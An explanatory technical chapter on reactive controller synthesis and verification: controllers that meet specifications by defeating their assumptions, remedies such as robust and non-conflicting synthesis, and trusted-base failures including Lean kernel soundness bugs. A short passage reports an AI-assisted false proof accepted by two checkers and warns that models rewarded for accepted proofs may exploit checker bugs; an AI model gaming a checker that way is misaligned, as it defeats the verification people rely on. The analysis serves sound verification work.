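A controller's specification is harder to judge than the Hopcroft–Tarjan contract because it usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". When an assumption fails during a run, the controller satisfies a specification of this form even if a guarantee fails too.

If a specification requires a controller to meet its guarantees only while certain assumptions hold, the controller can satisfy it by making an assumption fail. It can also stop working once an assumption has failed for some other reason. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares the first case to a coach who promises to win a match as long as nobody on the team gets injured. The coach could keep the promise by injuring a player shortly before the end.

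### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

One of their examples is an arbiter with a single client. It has two assumptions and one guarantee:

- G F r, so the client makes requests infinitely often.
- G (r → X (¬r W g)), so after a request the client makes no other request until it has a grant. The operator W works like U, except that the grant may never come.
- G (r → X g), the guarantee, so a grant follows every request at the next step.

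An arbiter that never grants anything meets this specification because it forces the client to break one of the assumptions. After the client's first request, making another would break the second assumption, and staying silent would break the first.

GR(1) tools use the stricter reading of the implication described earlier, which rules this arbiter out. The missing grant breaks a safety guarantee one step after the request, before the client has broken any safety assumption. But if the designer relaxes the guarantee to G (r → F g), the arbiter is allowed again, because the grant could still come later and so no single step violates the guarantee.

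Synthesis tools do produce such controllers. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) gave the GR(1) tool Slugs a maze with three columns and two rows. Two robots share the maze, and walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot must visit the upper left and lower right cells infinitely often. The other robot is assumed to visit the lower left and upper right cells infinitely often, so it can't block the middle forever.

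A sensible controller would wait for the other robot to pass through and then cross. The controller that Slugs synthesises waits until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there. The other robot can never reach that cell again, so the assumption fails and the controlled robot never has to visit the upper left cell. If the other robot doesn't move at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage, which has the same effect.

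Designers can avoid the problem by choosing assumptions that the controller can't influence. The earlier assumption that a request stays up until the arbiter grants it meets this condition, because a client can keep its request up whatever the arbiter does.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* describes an automatic check for assumptions that aren't safe. The check replaces the guarantees with an impossible one, then tests whether a controller could still win from some reachable state. If so, it must be winning by making an assumption fail. The relaxed arbiter specification above fails this check because the arbiter that never grants anything would still win.

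Specifications can fail the check yet produce good controllers, or pass it and produce bad ones, so the same pipeline also audits every controller before turning it into robot code. The paper compares several ways of specifying that a robot should retry failed actions, in applications ranging from a coffee maker to a quadcopter. Some of the specifications were realisable but produced controllers that entered cycles from which the robot could no longer reach its goal. The audit looks for these cycles and for deadlocks, and blocks any controller that has either.

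### Controllers that stop working after one violation

In another example from Bloem and colleagues, two clients share an arbiter that must grant each request in the step it arrives and never grant both clients at once. The assumption is that the clients never make requests in the same step. If they do so even once, the arbiter can ignore every later request and still meet the specification. A tool that looks for a small circuit might produce such an arbiter. The designer would presumably prefer one that drops one of the two clashing requests and then continues as before.

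GR(1)'s stricter reading doesn't help here, because the double request breaks a safety assumption.

In a larger system, a small violation of its assumptions can lead to a much larger failure. Suppose a flight control system has to work only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. When too many arrive, the specification allows it to serve none of them, even though it could serve most on time and the rest slightly late.

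### Four goals

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a controller:

- **Be correct.** Meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- **Don't be lazy.** Meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up.** If no controller can be sure of meeting the guarantees, try to meet them anyway.
- **Cooperate.** Let the environment meet its assumptions, or help it to do so.

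The second and third goals differ in what the controller can enforce. A flight control system that refuses to serve 101 planes is being lazy if it could serve them whatever they did, and giving up if it could serve them only as long as they didn't all declare an emergency at once.

Ordinary synthesis aims only for the first goal. The stricter reading of GR(1) adds some cooperation without extra computation, but a controller can still prevent the liveness assumptions from being met, as in the maze example.

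### Tolerating violations

The simplest way to make a controller rely less on assumptions is to delete some of them before synthesis, but designers usually add an assumption because the specification is unrealisable without it. k-resilient synthesis keeps the assumptions but requires the controller to meet all its guarantees despite up to k violations of safety assumptions, provided that it then gets a long enough period without violations to recover. When no controller can tolerate violations of every assumption, the tool shows the designer the possible trade-offs.

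This works only if the controller can still meet the guarantees after a violation. In the two-client example it cannot, because no arbiter can grant two clashing requests and also avoid a double grant, so even k = 1 is unrealisable.

Robust synthesis allows limited controller failures when the environment fails. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) counts each violation of a safety assumption as an environment failure and each violation of a safety guarantee as a system failure. It defines a system as robust if finitely many environment failures cause only finitely many system failures. Under this definition, a robust arbiter can drop one request after a clash but can't ignore all later requests.

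The definition sets no limit on how many failures one violation may cause. Other versions bound the ratio of system failures to environment failures. They can't count violations of liveness properties in the same way, because an event that hasn't happened yet may still happen. They also optimise for the worst case, so a controller may do no better than the worst case requires even when the environment is less adverse.

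Quantitative synthesis gives the designer more control by assigning penalties to events. For example, a penalty for every grant without a request leads the tool to choose an arbiter that avoids such grants, so the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for each situation. The penalties are hard to choose, because the designer has to decide how many late planes are as bad as one that the system never serves, and whether to judge a controller by its average penalty or its worst run. If they are chosen poorly, the tool can still produce an arbiter that behaves badly.

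### Trying when success isn't certain

The specification G F (o ∧ X i), where o is an output and i an input, requires that infinitely often the controller turns o on and the environment turns i on at the next step. No controller can force this, so ordinary synthesis reports "unrealisable" and returns no controller. Yet a controller that always keeps o on will satisfy the specification if the environment turns i on infinitely often, whereas keeping o off guarantees failure.

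Best-effort synthesis formalises this preference by looking for a strategy that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. Bloem and colleagues report that, for a single controller, finding a strategy that dominates all others, or showing that none exists, has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary LTL synthesis.

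But this doesn't prevent laziness if the goal is still the plain implication. An arbiter that ignores all requests after a clash already satisfies the implication, so no other arbiter can dominate it by granting those requests.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) describes strategies for tasks that end, which achieve the largest or most valuable set of goals that a robot can guarantee together. Another version also uses what the robot observes about its environment during the task, and always does at least as well.

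In cars and aircraft, a controller can also hand over to a human operator. One method from 2014 tracks whether the environment's behaviour matches a counterstrategy. It warns the operator some steps before a possible failure, but only if the environment is behaving like an adversary.

### Leaving the other side room

Majumdar and colleagues require the controller to be non-conflicting, which means that after any finite history, the environment must still have some way to meet its liveness assumptions. The parked robot violates this requirement as soon as it settles permanently in the lower left cell.

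A designer can't add this requirement as another LTL formula, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and the requirement is about what could still have happened. If the other robot never reaches its corner, it may have been blocked, or it may have been free to go there and not gone. A single run can look the same in both cases.

Their algorithm therefore builds the requirement into the game. Its running time still grows quadratically with the number of positions, as for ordinary GR(1), but the controllers are much larger:

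| Maze | States, ordinary | Time, ordinary | States, non-conflicting | Time, non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 columns, 2 rows | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 columns, 10 rows | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 columns, 20 rows | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 63 columns, 2 rows | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

All of the ordinary controllers in the table block the other robot, so they are small partly because they don't do the task. In a variant where the other robot could move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled one, blocking no longer worked. For the maze with 20 rows, the ordinary algorithm's controller then needed 3,926 states and the new algorithm's needed 6,000.

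A non-conflicting controller only has to leave the environment at least one way to meet its assumptions, and that way may be impractical. Suppose the other robot has reached the upper row and must return to the lower left to recharge before it continues. If the controlled robot is waiting in the middle, it leaves the route to the upper right open but blocks the way back. Formally, the other robot can still reach its goal, but its battery will run out first.

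### Combining the remedies

The two arbiter examples, with the relaxed guarantee in the first, show how little the remedies overlap:

| Method | Arbiter that never grants | Arbiter that ignores requests after a clash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | allowed | allowed |
| GR(1)'s stricter reading | allowed | allowed |
| k-resilient synthesis | allowed | no controller exists |
| Robust synthesis | allowed | ruled out |
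| Non-conflicting synthesis | ruled out | allowed |

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) shows that the direct way to compute a controller that is both robust and non-conflicting takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, which loses the main advantage of GR(1).

Their alternative is to choose between simpler strategies during operation. In their example, a vacuum cleaning robot must visit every room infinitely often, on the assumption that every door opens infinitely often. An ordinary controller could leave the robot where it blocks a door from opening, or stop visiting any rooms because one door stays shut. Instead, the tool prepares a non-conflicting strategy for every possible set of working doors, or 1,024 strategies for ten doors. The robot must then work out which doors are working.

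The robot keeps a score for each door. The score starts at 1 and falls by a fixed percentage, say 20%, at every step in which the door is shut, so after five such steps it is about 0.33. Each time the door opens, the score returns to 1 and the percentage shrinks. If the percentage halves each time, it is 5% after two openings, and five steps with the door shut then reduce the score only to about 0.77. At each step, the robot picks its strategy at random, favouring those that fit the current scores.

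Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot almost surely settles on the best strategy for the doors that actually keep opening. In their benchmarks this took at most a few hundred steps. Until then the robot may follow a strategy meant for a different set of doors, and the theorem gives no useful limit on how long that lasts. The proof also assumes a non-adversarial environment, in which the set of doors that keep opening doesn't depend on the robot's movements, as long as it doesn't block them, and the gaps between openings are bounded. A person who shuts a door whenever the robot approaches would break the first condition.

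### Changing the specification after deployment

When a deployed controller encounters behaviour that its assumptions excluded, engineers can also revise the specification and synthesise a new controller. If the revised assumptions are too weak to support the old guarantees, the specification becomes unrealisable, and engineers may be tempted to drop guarantees until a tool can produce a controller.

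*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of an arbiter for a bus that a third party can lock. The signal a is on when the bus is available. One guarantee, G (¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)), forbids grants while the bus is locked, and the assumption G a rules out the bus ever being locked. In operation, the bus is locked at the first step. An earlier repair method, from 2023, deleted both the assumption and the guarantee. The resulting specification was realisable, but the new arbiter could grant access to a locked bus.

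That was unnecessary. Weakening the assumption to G F a, which means the bus is available infinitely often, allows for the observed lock and keeps every guarantee, because the arbiter only has to wait until the bus is available.

The paper also suggests the assumption that the bus is never locked during a grant, G ((g1 ∨ g2) → a). This is logically equivalent to the guarantee against granting a locked bus, though it looks just as harmless. Under the plain implication, an arbiter that granted a locked bus would break both the assumption and the guarantee, and so would still meet the specification. G F a avoids this because the arbiter cannot influence a.

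Realisability is therefore a poor test of a revision, because replacing every line of the specification with "true" always passes it. Georgescu and colleagues prefer revisions with stronger guarantees and, where the guarantees are equal, the strongest assumptions that still allow what happened. The second preference is unusual, since most work on specifications favours the weakest assumptions. They argue that one observation is a poor basis for a broad generalisation. If engineers relax the assumptions in the wrong direction, the next unexpected event may force them to relax them in another direction too, and the guarantees may not hold after both changes.

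However, stronger assumptions exclude more environment behaviour, so the next violation is likely to come sooner. After that violation, the controller is again free to do anything until someone revises the specification.

Sometimes a specification's logic doesn't determine which guarantee to keep. A mine pump must switch on after a high-water alarm and off after a methane alarm, on the assumption that the two alarms never sound together. If they do, either guarantee can be kept, but not both. An engineer knows to keep the methane rule because running the pump could cause an explosion, but the formulas don't include that information.

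The researchers compared their method, which weakens individual lines, with one that deletes them, on five small case studies that included the arbiter and the mine pump. Deletion lost guarantees in three of the five, while the new method reportedly kept all the guarantees in every case. But if the mine pump's guarantees have the form above, no controller can meet both after the alarms sound together, so the revised assumptions must still fail on every such run that the controller allows. Keeping the guarantees in the specification would then not ensure that the controller meets them in the situation that prompted the revision.

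The search also produced 4,571 candidate specifications for the mine pump alone. The paper describes the search as too slow to use while a system is running, so engineers would have to predict likely violations and prepare specifications for them in advance.

Other methods limit what a revision can change. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems that slow down as they age. Its algorithm changes only the time limits in a specification, for example from five seconds to eight, and either finds the strictest limits the system can still meet or shows that none would work. Someone still has to decide whether the new limits are acceptable.

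When an assumption in its specification fails, a robot may be able to keep its original task if it can learn a new skill. The system in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) relaxes the failed assumption and then suggests a skill that would make the task possible again, such as taking a walkway when the usual aisle doesn't work. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers after such failures.

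### Why reading the controller seldom reveals the fault

Synthesised controllers can be hard to read, so an engineer may not catch a lazy or obstructive one by reviewing it like handwritten code. Kress-Gazit and Torfah print handwritten and synthesised arbiters side by side. For two clients, the handwritten program is a loop with one "if" per client, while the synthesised one has four numbered states. A third client adds one "if" to the handwritten program, but the synthesised version grows to 15 states with dozens of conditions for moving between them.

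A programmer would usually name those states or explain them in comments. In the synthesised code they have only numbers, and the code doesn't show which outputs the specification required and which the tool happened to choose. In a lazy controller, the faulty part also looks like the rest of the code, and it runs only after an assumption has failed.

Smaller controllers are easier to read. For one component of the AMBA bus, a standard tool produced a controller with 14 states and 61 cycles. Bounded synthesis reduced this to 7 states and 19 cycles, and limiting the cycles as well reduced it to 7 states and 7 cycles.

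According to *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers generally agree that simpler strategies are better because they are easier to understand and cheaper to maintain. But in the 20-row maze, a preference for small controllers would select the wrong one, because the controller that blocks the other robot has 64 states and the one that does the task has 5,799. However, an engineer reading the ten-state controller for the smallest maze might well notice that the robot parks and never leaves.

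Several tools try to explain a controller instead of only shrinking it:

- A skeleton marks each output in each state as on, off or open, where "open" means that the specification allows either. For the arbiter that serves client 1 first, the skeleton shows that the tool chose this order itself. After a broken assumption in the two-client example, every output would be open, which should alert the designer to the missing requirements.
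- *Explainable Reactive Synthesis* (2020) builds the controller one requirement at a time. At each step the user sees a run on which the previous version fails the new requirement, along with the smallest change that repairs it. An arbiter might begin by granting nothing, for instance, and change when a run shows client 1 waiting forever. This explains why each change was needed, but it can't explain a requirement that nobody wrote.
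- Pruning hides the states that a controller rarely visits. That makes ordinary operation easier to follow, but it may also hide the states that follow a broken assumption.

Simulation has a similar weakness. If the simulated clients never make a forbidden double request, a lazy arbiter works in every run, so some scenarios have to break the assumptions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* describes another useful approach, by Maoz and colleagues, which generates a scenario for each line of the specification. In the parked robot example, a request for a scenario in which the other robot keeps reaching its corner would fail, pointing directly to the fault.

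There is little evidence on how much these aids help people. The survey by Kress-Gazit and Torfah reports no user study of controllers comparable to the study of programming by example described earlier. It measures readability by counting states and cycles, which does not test whether an engineer would find more faults in the AMBA component with 7 cycles than in the one with 61.

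## What the proof takes for granted: checker, runtime and physical model

A controller with a well-chosen specification and a valid proof can still fail when it runs on a real machine. The proof concerns a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and it assumes that the real ones match. The parts it assumes to be correct without proving them form the trusted base. For the water tank's controller, they include:

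| Layer | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Proof checker or synthesis tool | It accepts only valid proofs, or returns only correct controllers |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code means |
| Runtime | The language's built-in routines for memory, arithmetic and input work correctly |
| Unproved code | The surrounding code passes on the right inputs and carries out the outputs |
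| Hardware | The processor and memory work without faults |
| Sensors and pump | The gauge shows the true level, and the pump adds what the controller requests |
| Physical model | Users never draw more than 2 units in a step |

### Bugs around the proved code

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data shorter than a gigabyte and decompressing the result gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break it. The tester removed the proofs and documentation so that the Claude agent looking for bugs wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program malformed or random inputs, for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs.

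They found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs outside the proofs:

- **Lean's runtime had a buffer overflow.** To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24, and it calculated that sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it reserved 23 bytes, then tried to read n bytes into them. Every version of Lean 4 released until then had this bug.
- **The archive parser could crash.** It read a file's claimed size from the archive and requested that much memory without checking the claim. The project contained no theorems about the parser.

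A 156-byte archive could trigger either bug. The ordinary unzip program compares the claimed size with the file's actual length, and the same check in lean-zip's parser would have stopped both attacks.

The clean result for the remaining code is impressive, but it is only partly due to the proofs. Lean checks array accesses and manages memory itself, so even unproved Lean code should have few memory faults, and the parser had none of its own.

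An older study found the same pattern in larger systems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
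| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted tool can report success for an incorrect program |
| Specifications and test cases | 2 | The specification allows a server to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems. The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long. The researchers therefore built a toolkit that tests only the trusted base, mainly where proved and unproved code meet, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the results give testers good reason to start with the code that connects the proof to the outside world.

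### Compilers and hardware

A proof about source code applies to the machine code only if the compiler is correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the outputs of the compiled programs. In three years it exposed more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

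Csmith found wrong-code bugs in the unproved parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. The paper, as quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that by early 2011 about six years of processor time had produced no wrong-code error in CompCert's development version. Csmith had also found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, but those bugs were absent from CompCert. Yang and colleagues add that a verified compiler is only as good as its description of the two languages it translates between.

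A proof can also depend on a compiler. Lean lets a user settle a calculation by compiling it and running the result, which is faster than having the kernel work through each step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose logical definition and compiled code disagreed. For a request to extract one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole original string. Combining the two results gave a proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

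The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's report on the proof listed the use of compiled code as an extra assumption. A reviewer who reads the report can reject such proofs, or accept them knowing they also depend on the compiler.

Two controllers that meet the same specification can react very differently to a hardware fault. For example, the arbiter that grants the resource to its two clients in turn can store its state in two ways. One version stores a single bit, grants client 1 when the bit is on and client 2 when it is off, and flips it at every step. If radiation changes the bit, the turns get out of order, but the arbiter never grants both clients at once. Another version stores one bit per client, grants a client when its bit is on, and swaps the two bits at every step. If a fault leaves both bits on, swapping them changes nothing, so the arbiter grants both clients at every step from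 then on. Both versions have a valid proof, because the specification assumes that memory never changes by itself.

### A false disproof that passed two checkers

A bug in the proof checker is more serious than a bug in one program, because it can make any statement provable. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted it.

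The Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs:

1. When one data type contains another, Lean's kernel generates a simplified auxiliary type. Some parameters disappear in the process, and the kernel never checked them. An invalid expression could hide there.
2. nanoda did check that place, but it failed to confirm that an expression selecting a field from a record named the right type of record.

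The false proof passed both checkers because it put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel didn't check. nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel.

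Nobody would trigger the kernel bug by accident, because Lean's normal front end catches the invalid expression. An attacker needs code that passes definitions straight to the kernel, but Brossard (2026) points out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that building or importing someone else's project can run such code. Brossard also quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, who expects more such cases because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". This matters for code generation because a model may be rewarded for every proof the checker accepts.

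The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the fix on 28 July. It was the second kernel repair in a week. The first, in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), concerned a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. More followed in August, when the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) described several further ways to prove a false statement. They put the value of a second checker to the test:

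| Cause | Did nanoda also fail? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (the Collatz case) | Yes, in an outdated version, through a different bug |
| A wrong test for whether an expression is a proposition | Yes, it accepted the same false proof |
| Stored comparison results that depended on the order of earlier comparisons | No |
| A counter in Lean's runtime that could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | No, because nanoda doesn't use that runtime |

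The last bug was in the runtime beneath the checker, so no review of the kernel's logic would have found it. The second bug is the most worrying for anyone who relies on independent checkers, because two implementations had the same error. Butler and Finelli's example of 27 separately written programs that often failed on the same inputs suggests that this will happen again.

### The libcrux dispute

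The dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, is about what "verified" covers. Cryspen defended the proved code, and its critics responded by pointing out mistakes in the specifications and proofs.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (February 2026) set out Cryspen's position. The proofs apply only to certain modules, and users must also trust the Rust compiler, the system libraries, the proof tool F* and Hax, which translates Rust into F*. He acknowledged recent bugs, including one of his own in a substitute routine for processors that lack a certain instruction and another in an unproved wrapper, but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also warned that compilers can make constant-time code leak secrets through its timing, and that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is free of such leaks.

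The developers of HACL*, a library used in Firefox and Linux, generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and added 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years they twice found bugs in the specifications, and bugs in the unproved C were more common.

The auditing firm Symbolic Software, which refers to Cryspen as "CE Labs", answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*. It described three mistakes in libcrux's formal files for ML-KEM, a standard for encryption that resists quantum computers:

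- The specification of decompression used the wrong rounding constant. For one setting it turned 0 into 832, where the standard requires 0.
- The specification of encryption left out a mathematical transform before an addition.
- A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, fit into a single bit.

Running the checker should have exposed each of these, but by default the build accepted the proofs in the relevant modules without running it. The project's status page listed those modules as fully verified.

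Symbolic Software agrees that the running code was correct in the first two cases, and the third mistake is in a proof. The three cases therefore don't contradict Bhargavan's sentence about code, but they do contradict the status page. If a program is correct but its proof is unchecked and uses a wrong specification, users get correct encryption today but no protection against errors introduced by the next change to the code. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, since one sells verified cryptography and the other sells audits, but the formulas are public and anyone can check that (0 + 1664) / 2 is 832.

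*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unproved code. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects and had begun to examine Hax, which translates code for the prover F*. If Hax mistranslates a function, the F* proof applies to a different function from the one that runs.

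Before relying on a verified library, a user should ask for a list of the modules whose proofs the checker skipped and a record of a run in which it skipped none.

### Making the trusted base smaller

A small kernel keeps most of a proof system out of the trusted base, because it rejects faulty proofs wherever they come from. The kernel itself can also be proved correct. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) does this for a small prover, down to the machine code that runs it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a correctness proof for parts of Lean's kernel, and the work has already exposed one soundness bug. Each such proof needs its own checker, so these proofs reduce the amount of code that must be trusted but cannot eliminate it.

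A second checker helps most when different people wrote it in a different language with a different runtime. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, plans to make rechecking routine by February 2027, with one command that runs every checker it ships. The Lean Kernel Arena compares checkers on 97 invalid proofs, many of which exploit past bugs. In late November 2026, Lean's kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, while several other checkers accepted some. Rejecting all 97 shows that a checker resists known attacks, but does not prove that it is correct.

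Model-checking a synthesised controller serves as a second check, even when the synthesis tool is correct by construction. When Egolf and colleagues did this in March 2026, the check timed out after ten minutes on 42 of ltlsynt's 396 circuits, so users have to trust the tool for those. The check also requires trusting the model checker and the program that translates the specification into the model checker's language. If the translation is wrong, the check can confirm a controller for the wrong specification.

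Proof-producing synthesis could make such checks easier. The tool would return evidence along with the controller, and a simple checker would examine it. For the tank with the strong pump, the evidence is the list of safe levels. The checker confirms, for each of the 12 combinations of level and draw, that the controller's response leads to a level on the list. For liveness properties, the numbers that bounded synthesis assigns to pairs of states can serve as evidence. Finding the list or the numbers is usually the hard part, and the checker doesn't have to do it. But a circuit with 50 memory cells has about 10¹⁵ states, so the evidence would need a compact form, and checking that form can be hard too.

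### When the tank doesn't match its model

These measures protect the reasoning, but they don't check whether the model describes the real tank. The controller with the strong pump adds whatever users draw, up to 2 units, and the proof assumes that they never draw more. Suppose a new customer raises the possible draw to 3. The proof is still valid, because it covers only draws of up to 2, but the pump can't keep up. If users draw 3 at every step, a full tank loses one unit per step and reads 0 after four steps.

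The outcome could be worse with a synthesised controller. A draw of 3 never occurs in the game, so the tool may assign any response to it, and will probably assign whichever makes the circuit smallest. If that response is to leave the pump off, a full tank runs dry during the second step with a draw of 3.

Even a small error in the model can be enough to take the tank out of range. Suppose the pump delivers 1.9 units when the controller requests 2, and users draw 2 at every step. A full tank then stays in range for 30 steps and leaves it on the 31st. The original game gave the pump exactly the capacity it needed, which works in a model with whole numbers but leaves no margin for a real pump that delivers slightly less.

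*Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) describes how to build uncertainty into the model. For each state and command, the model has a set of possible next states instead of just one, and the environment chooses among them. The set can represent a motor that doesn't follow commands exactly, people walking through a robot's workspace, or parts of a map that the robot hasn't seen yet. A controller that meets its specification whatever the environment chooses is safe for any behaviour within the set.

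### Turning real numbers into a finite game

Game-solving algorithms need finitely many positions, but a real water level can take infinitely many values. Engineers therefore divide the values into cells and treat each cell as one position.

A slightly different tank shows how this works. The level must again stay between 1 and 4 at the end of each step, but users may now draw any amount from 0 to 1. The pump is either off or on, adds 1.5 when on, and has to be set before the draw. With three cells, the possible levels after one step are:

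| Level now | Next level, pump off | Next level, pump on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 | 3 to 5.5 |

Each range covers every starting level in the cell and every permitted draw. The pump must be on in the lowest cell and off in the highest, and either choice is safe in the middle. A controller that follows these rules wins the finite game. It is also safe for the real-valued tank, because every move of the real level corresponds to a move the game allows.

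The tool can report failure even when a controller exists, as it would with only two cells that meet at level 3. The lower cell then has no safe setting, because leaving the pump off could take the level from 1 to 0, and turning it on could take it from just under 3 to almost 4.5. So "unrealisable" may only mean that the cells are too coarse or badly placed, and smaller cells might succeed.

Using smaller cells quickly increases the computation needed when a system has several variables. A pendulum has two, its angle and its speed of rotation. A drone that moves in a vertical plane has six, and one that moves freely in space has twelve. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals gives these systems 10⁴, 10¹² and 10²⁴ cells, respectively.

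A designer can change the formula as well as the model. In LTL, tank levels of 1.01 and 2.5 are equally acceptable. Signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to real-valued signals, can also measure how well a run satisfies a requirement. For the tank, this measure could be the smallest distance between the level and either limit during the run, and the designer could require it to be at least 0.2.

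### Bounds on disturbance, measurement error and delay

The table also gives a simpler controller: turn the pump on when the gauge reads below a threshold t, and off otherwise. Any t from 2 to 2.5 works if everything is exact. Now suppose that leaks, rain and an imprecise pump can change the level by up to δ per step, and that the gauge can be wrong by up to ε. There are two cases to check:

- **Pump on.** The gauge reads below t, so the true level is below t + ε. The worst case is that nobody draws and the level rises by 1.5 + δ. To stay at or below 4, the tank needs t + ε + 1.5 + δ ≤ 4.
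- **Pump off.** The true level is at least t − ε. The worst case is a draw of 1 and a further loss of δ. To stay at or above 1, the tank needs t − ε − 1 − δ ≥ 1.

Together these give

2 + δ + ε ≤ t ≤ 2.5 − δ − ε

A suitable threshold exists only if δ + ε is at most 0.25. An engineer can meet this bound with a good gauge and a mediocre pump, or the other way round.

Delay acts like extra measurement error, because the level changes before the controller receives the reading. If the reading is a tenth of a step old and the flows are steady, the level may since have fallen by 0.1 or risen by 0.15. Without other errors, the threshold must then lie between 2.1 and 2.35. This range allows a combined disturbance and gauge error of only about 0.12.

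If the reading is a whole step old, no controller can guarantee safety. The reading gives the level only to within one unit, and the controller may have to act when the level could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.8. Turning the pump on could then raise the level to 4.3, and leaving it off could lower the level to 0.8.

The guarantee holds only while the model's bounds hold. Suppose the gauge sticks at 3, which breaks the bound ε. The controller leaves the pump off, and if users draw 1 unit per step, a tank that started at 3 falls out of range on the third step. A monitor that compares the readings with the model wouldn't detect the fault, because the level would also stay constant with the pump off if nobody drew any water. A gauge stuck at 2 would be easier to detect if the pump came on, because the level should then rise by at least 0.5 minus the permitted errors.

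Some disturbances have no firm upper limit. For these, Yin and colleagues describe stochastic models, which give each next state a probability. The guarantee then becomes "the specification holds with probability at least 1 − ε" (here ε is a probability, not a gauge error). Such a guarantee depends heavily on the time span. If each one-minute step has an independent one-in-a-million chance that the draw exceeds its bound, the chance of at least one such draw in a year is about 41%. The probabilities are also assumptions based on past data, and a new customer can make them wrong.

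### Learned controllers and their certificates

Many modern controllers are neural networks trained in simulation rather than machines built from a formula. A certificate can show that such a network is safe, which can't be seen by reading its weights. The certificate is a function of the system's state that satisfies conditions that imply safety or stability.

A barrier certificate is a function B for safety properties. It has to meet three conditions:

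1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is still at most 0 after the next step, whatever the environment does within its bounds.

The system starts where B is at most 0 and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the on-off tank, B(x) = |x − 2.5| − 1.5 works with any threshold from 2 to 2.5, because B is at most 0 exactly when the level is between 1 and 4.

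A network could learn the right threshold but also turn the pump on in a band 0.0003 wide near level 3. If nobody draws, the level then rises to about 4.5. The band covers one ten-thousandth of the permitted range, so a test of 1,000 random levels would miss it about nine times out of ten. Condition 3 fails inside the band, and a solver that covers every level will find the failure.

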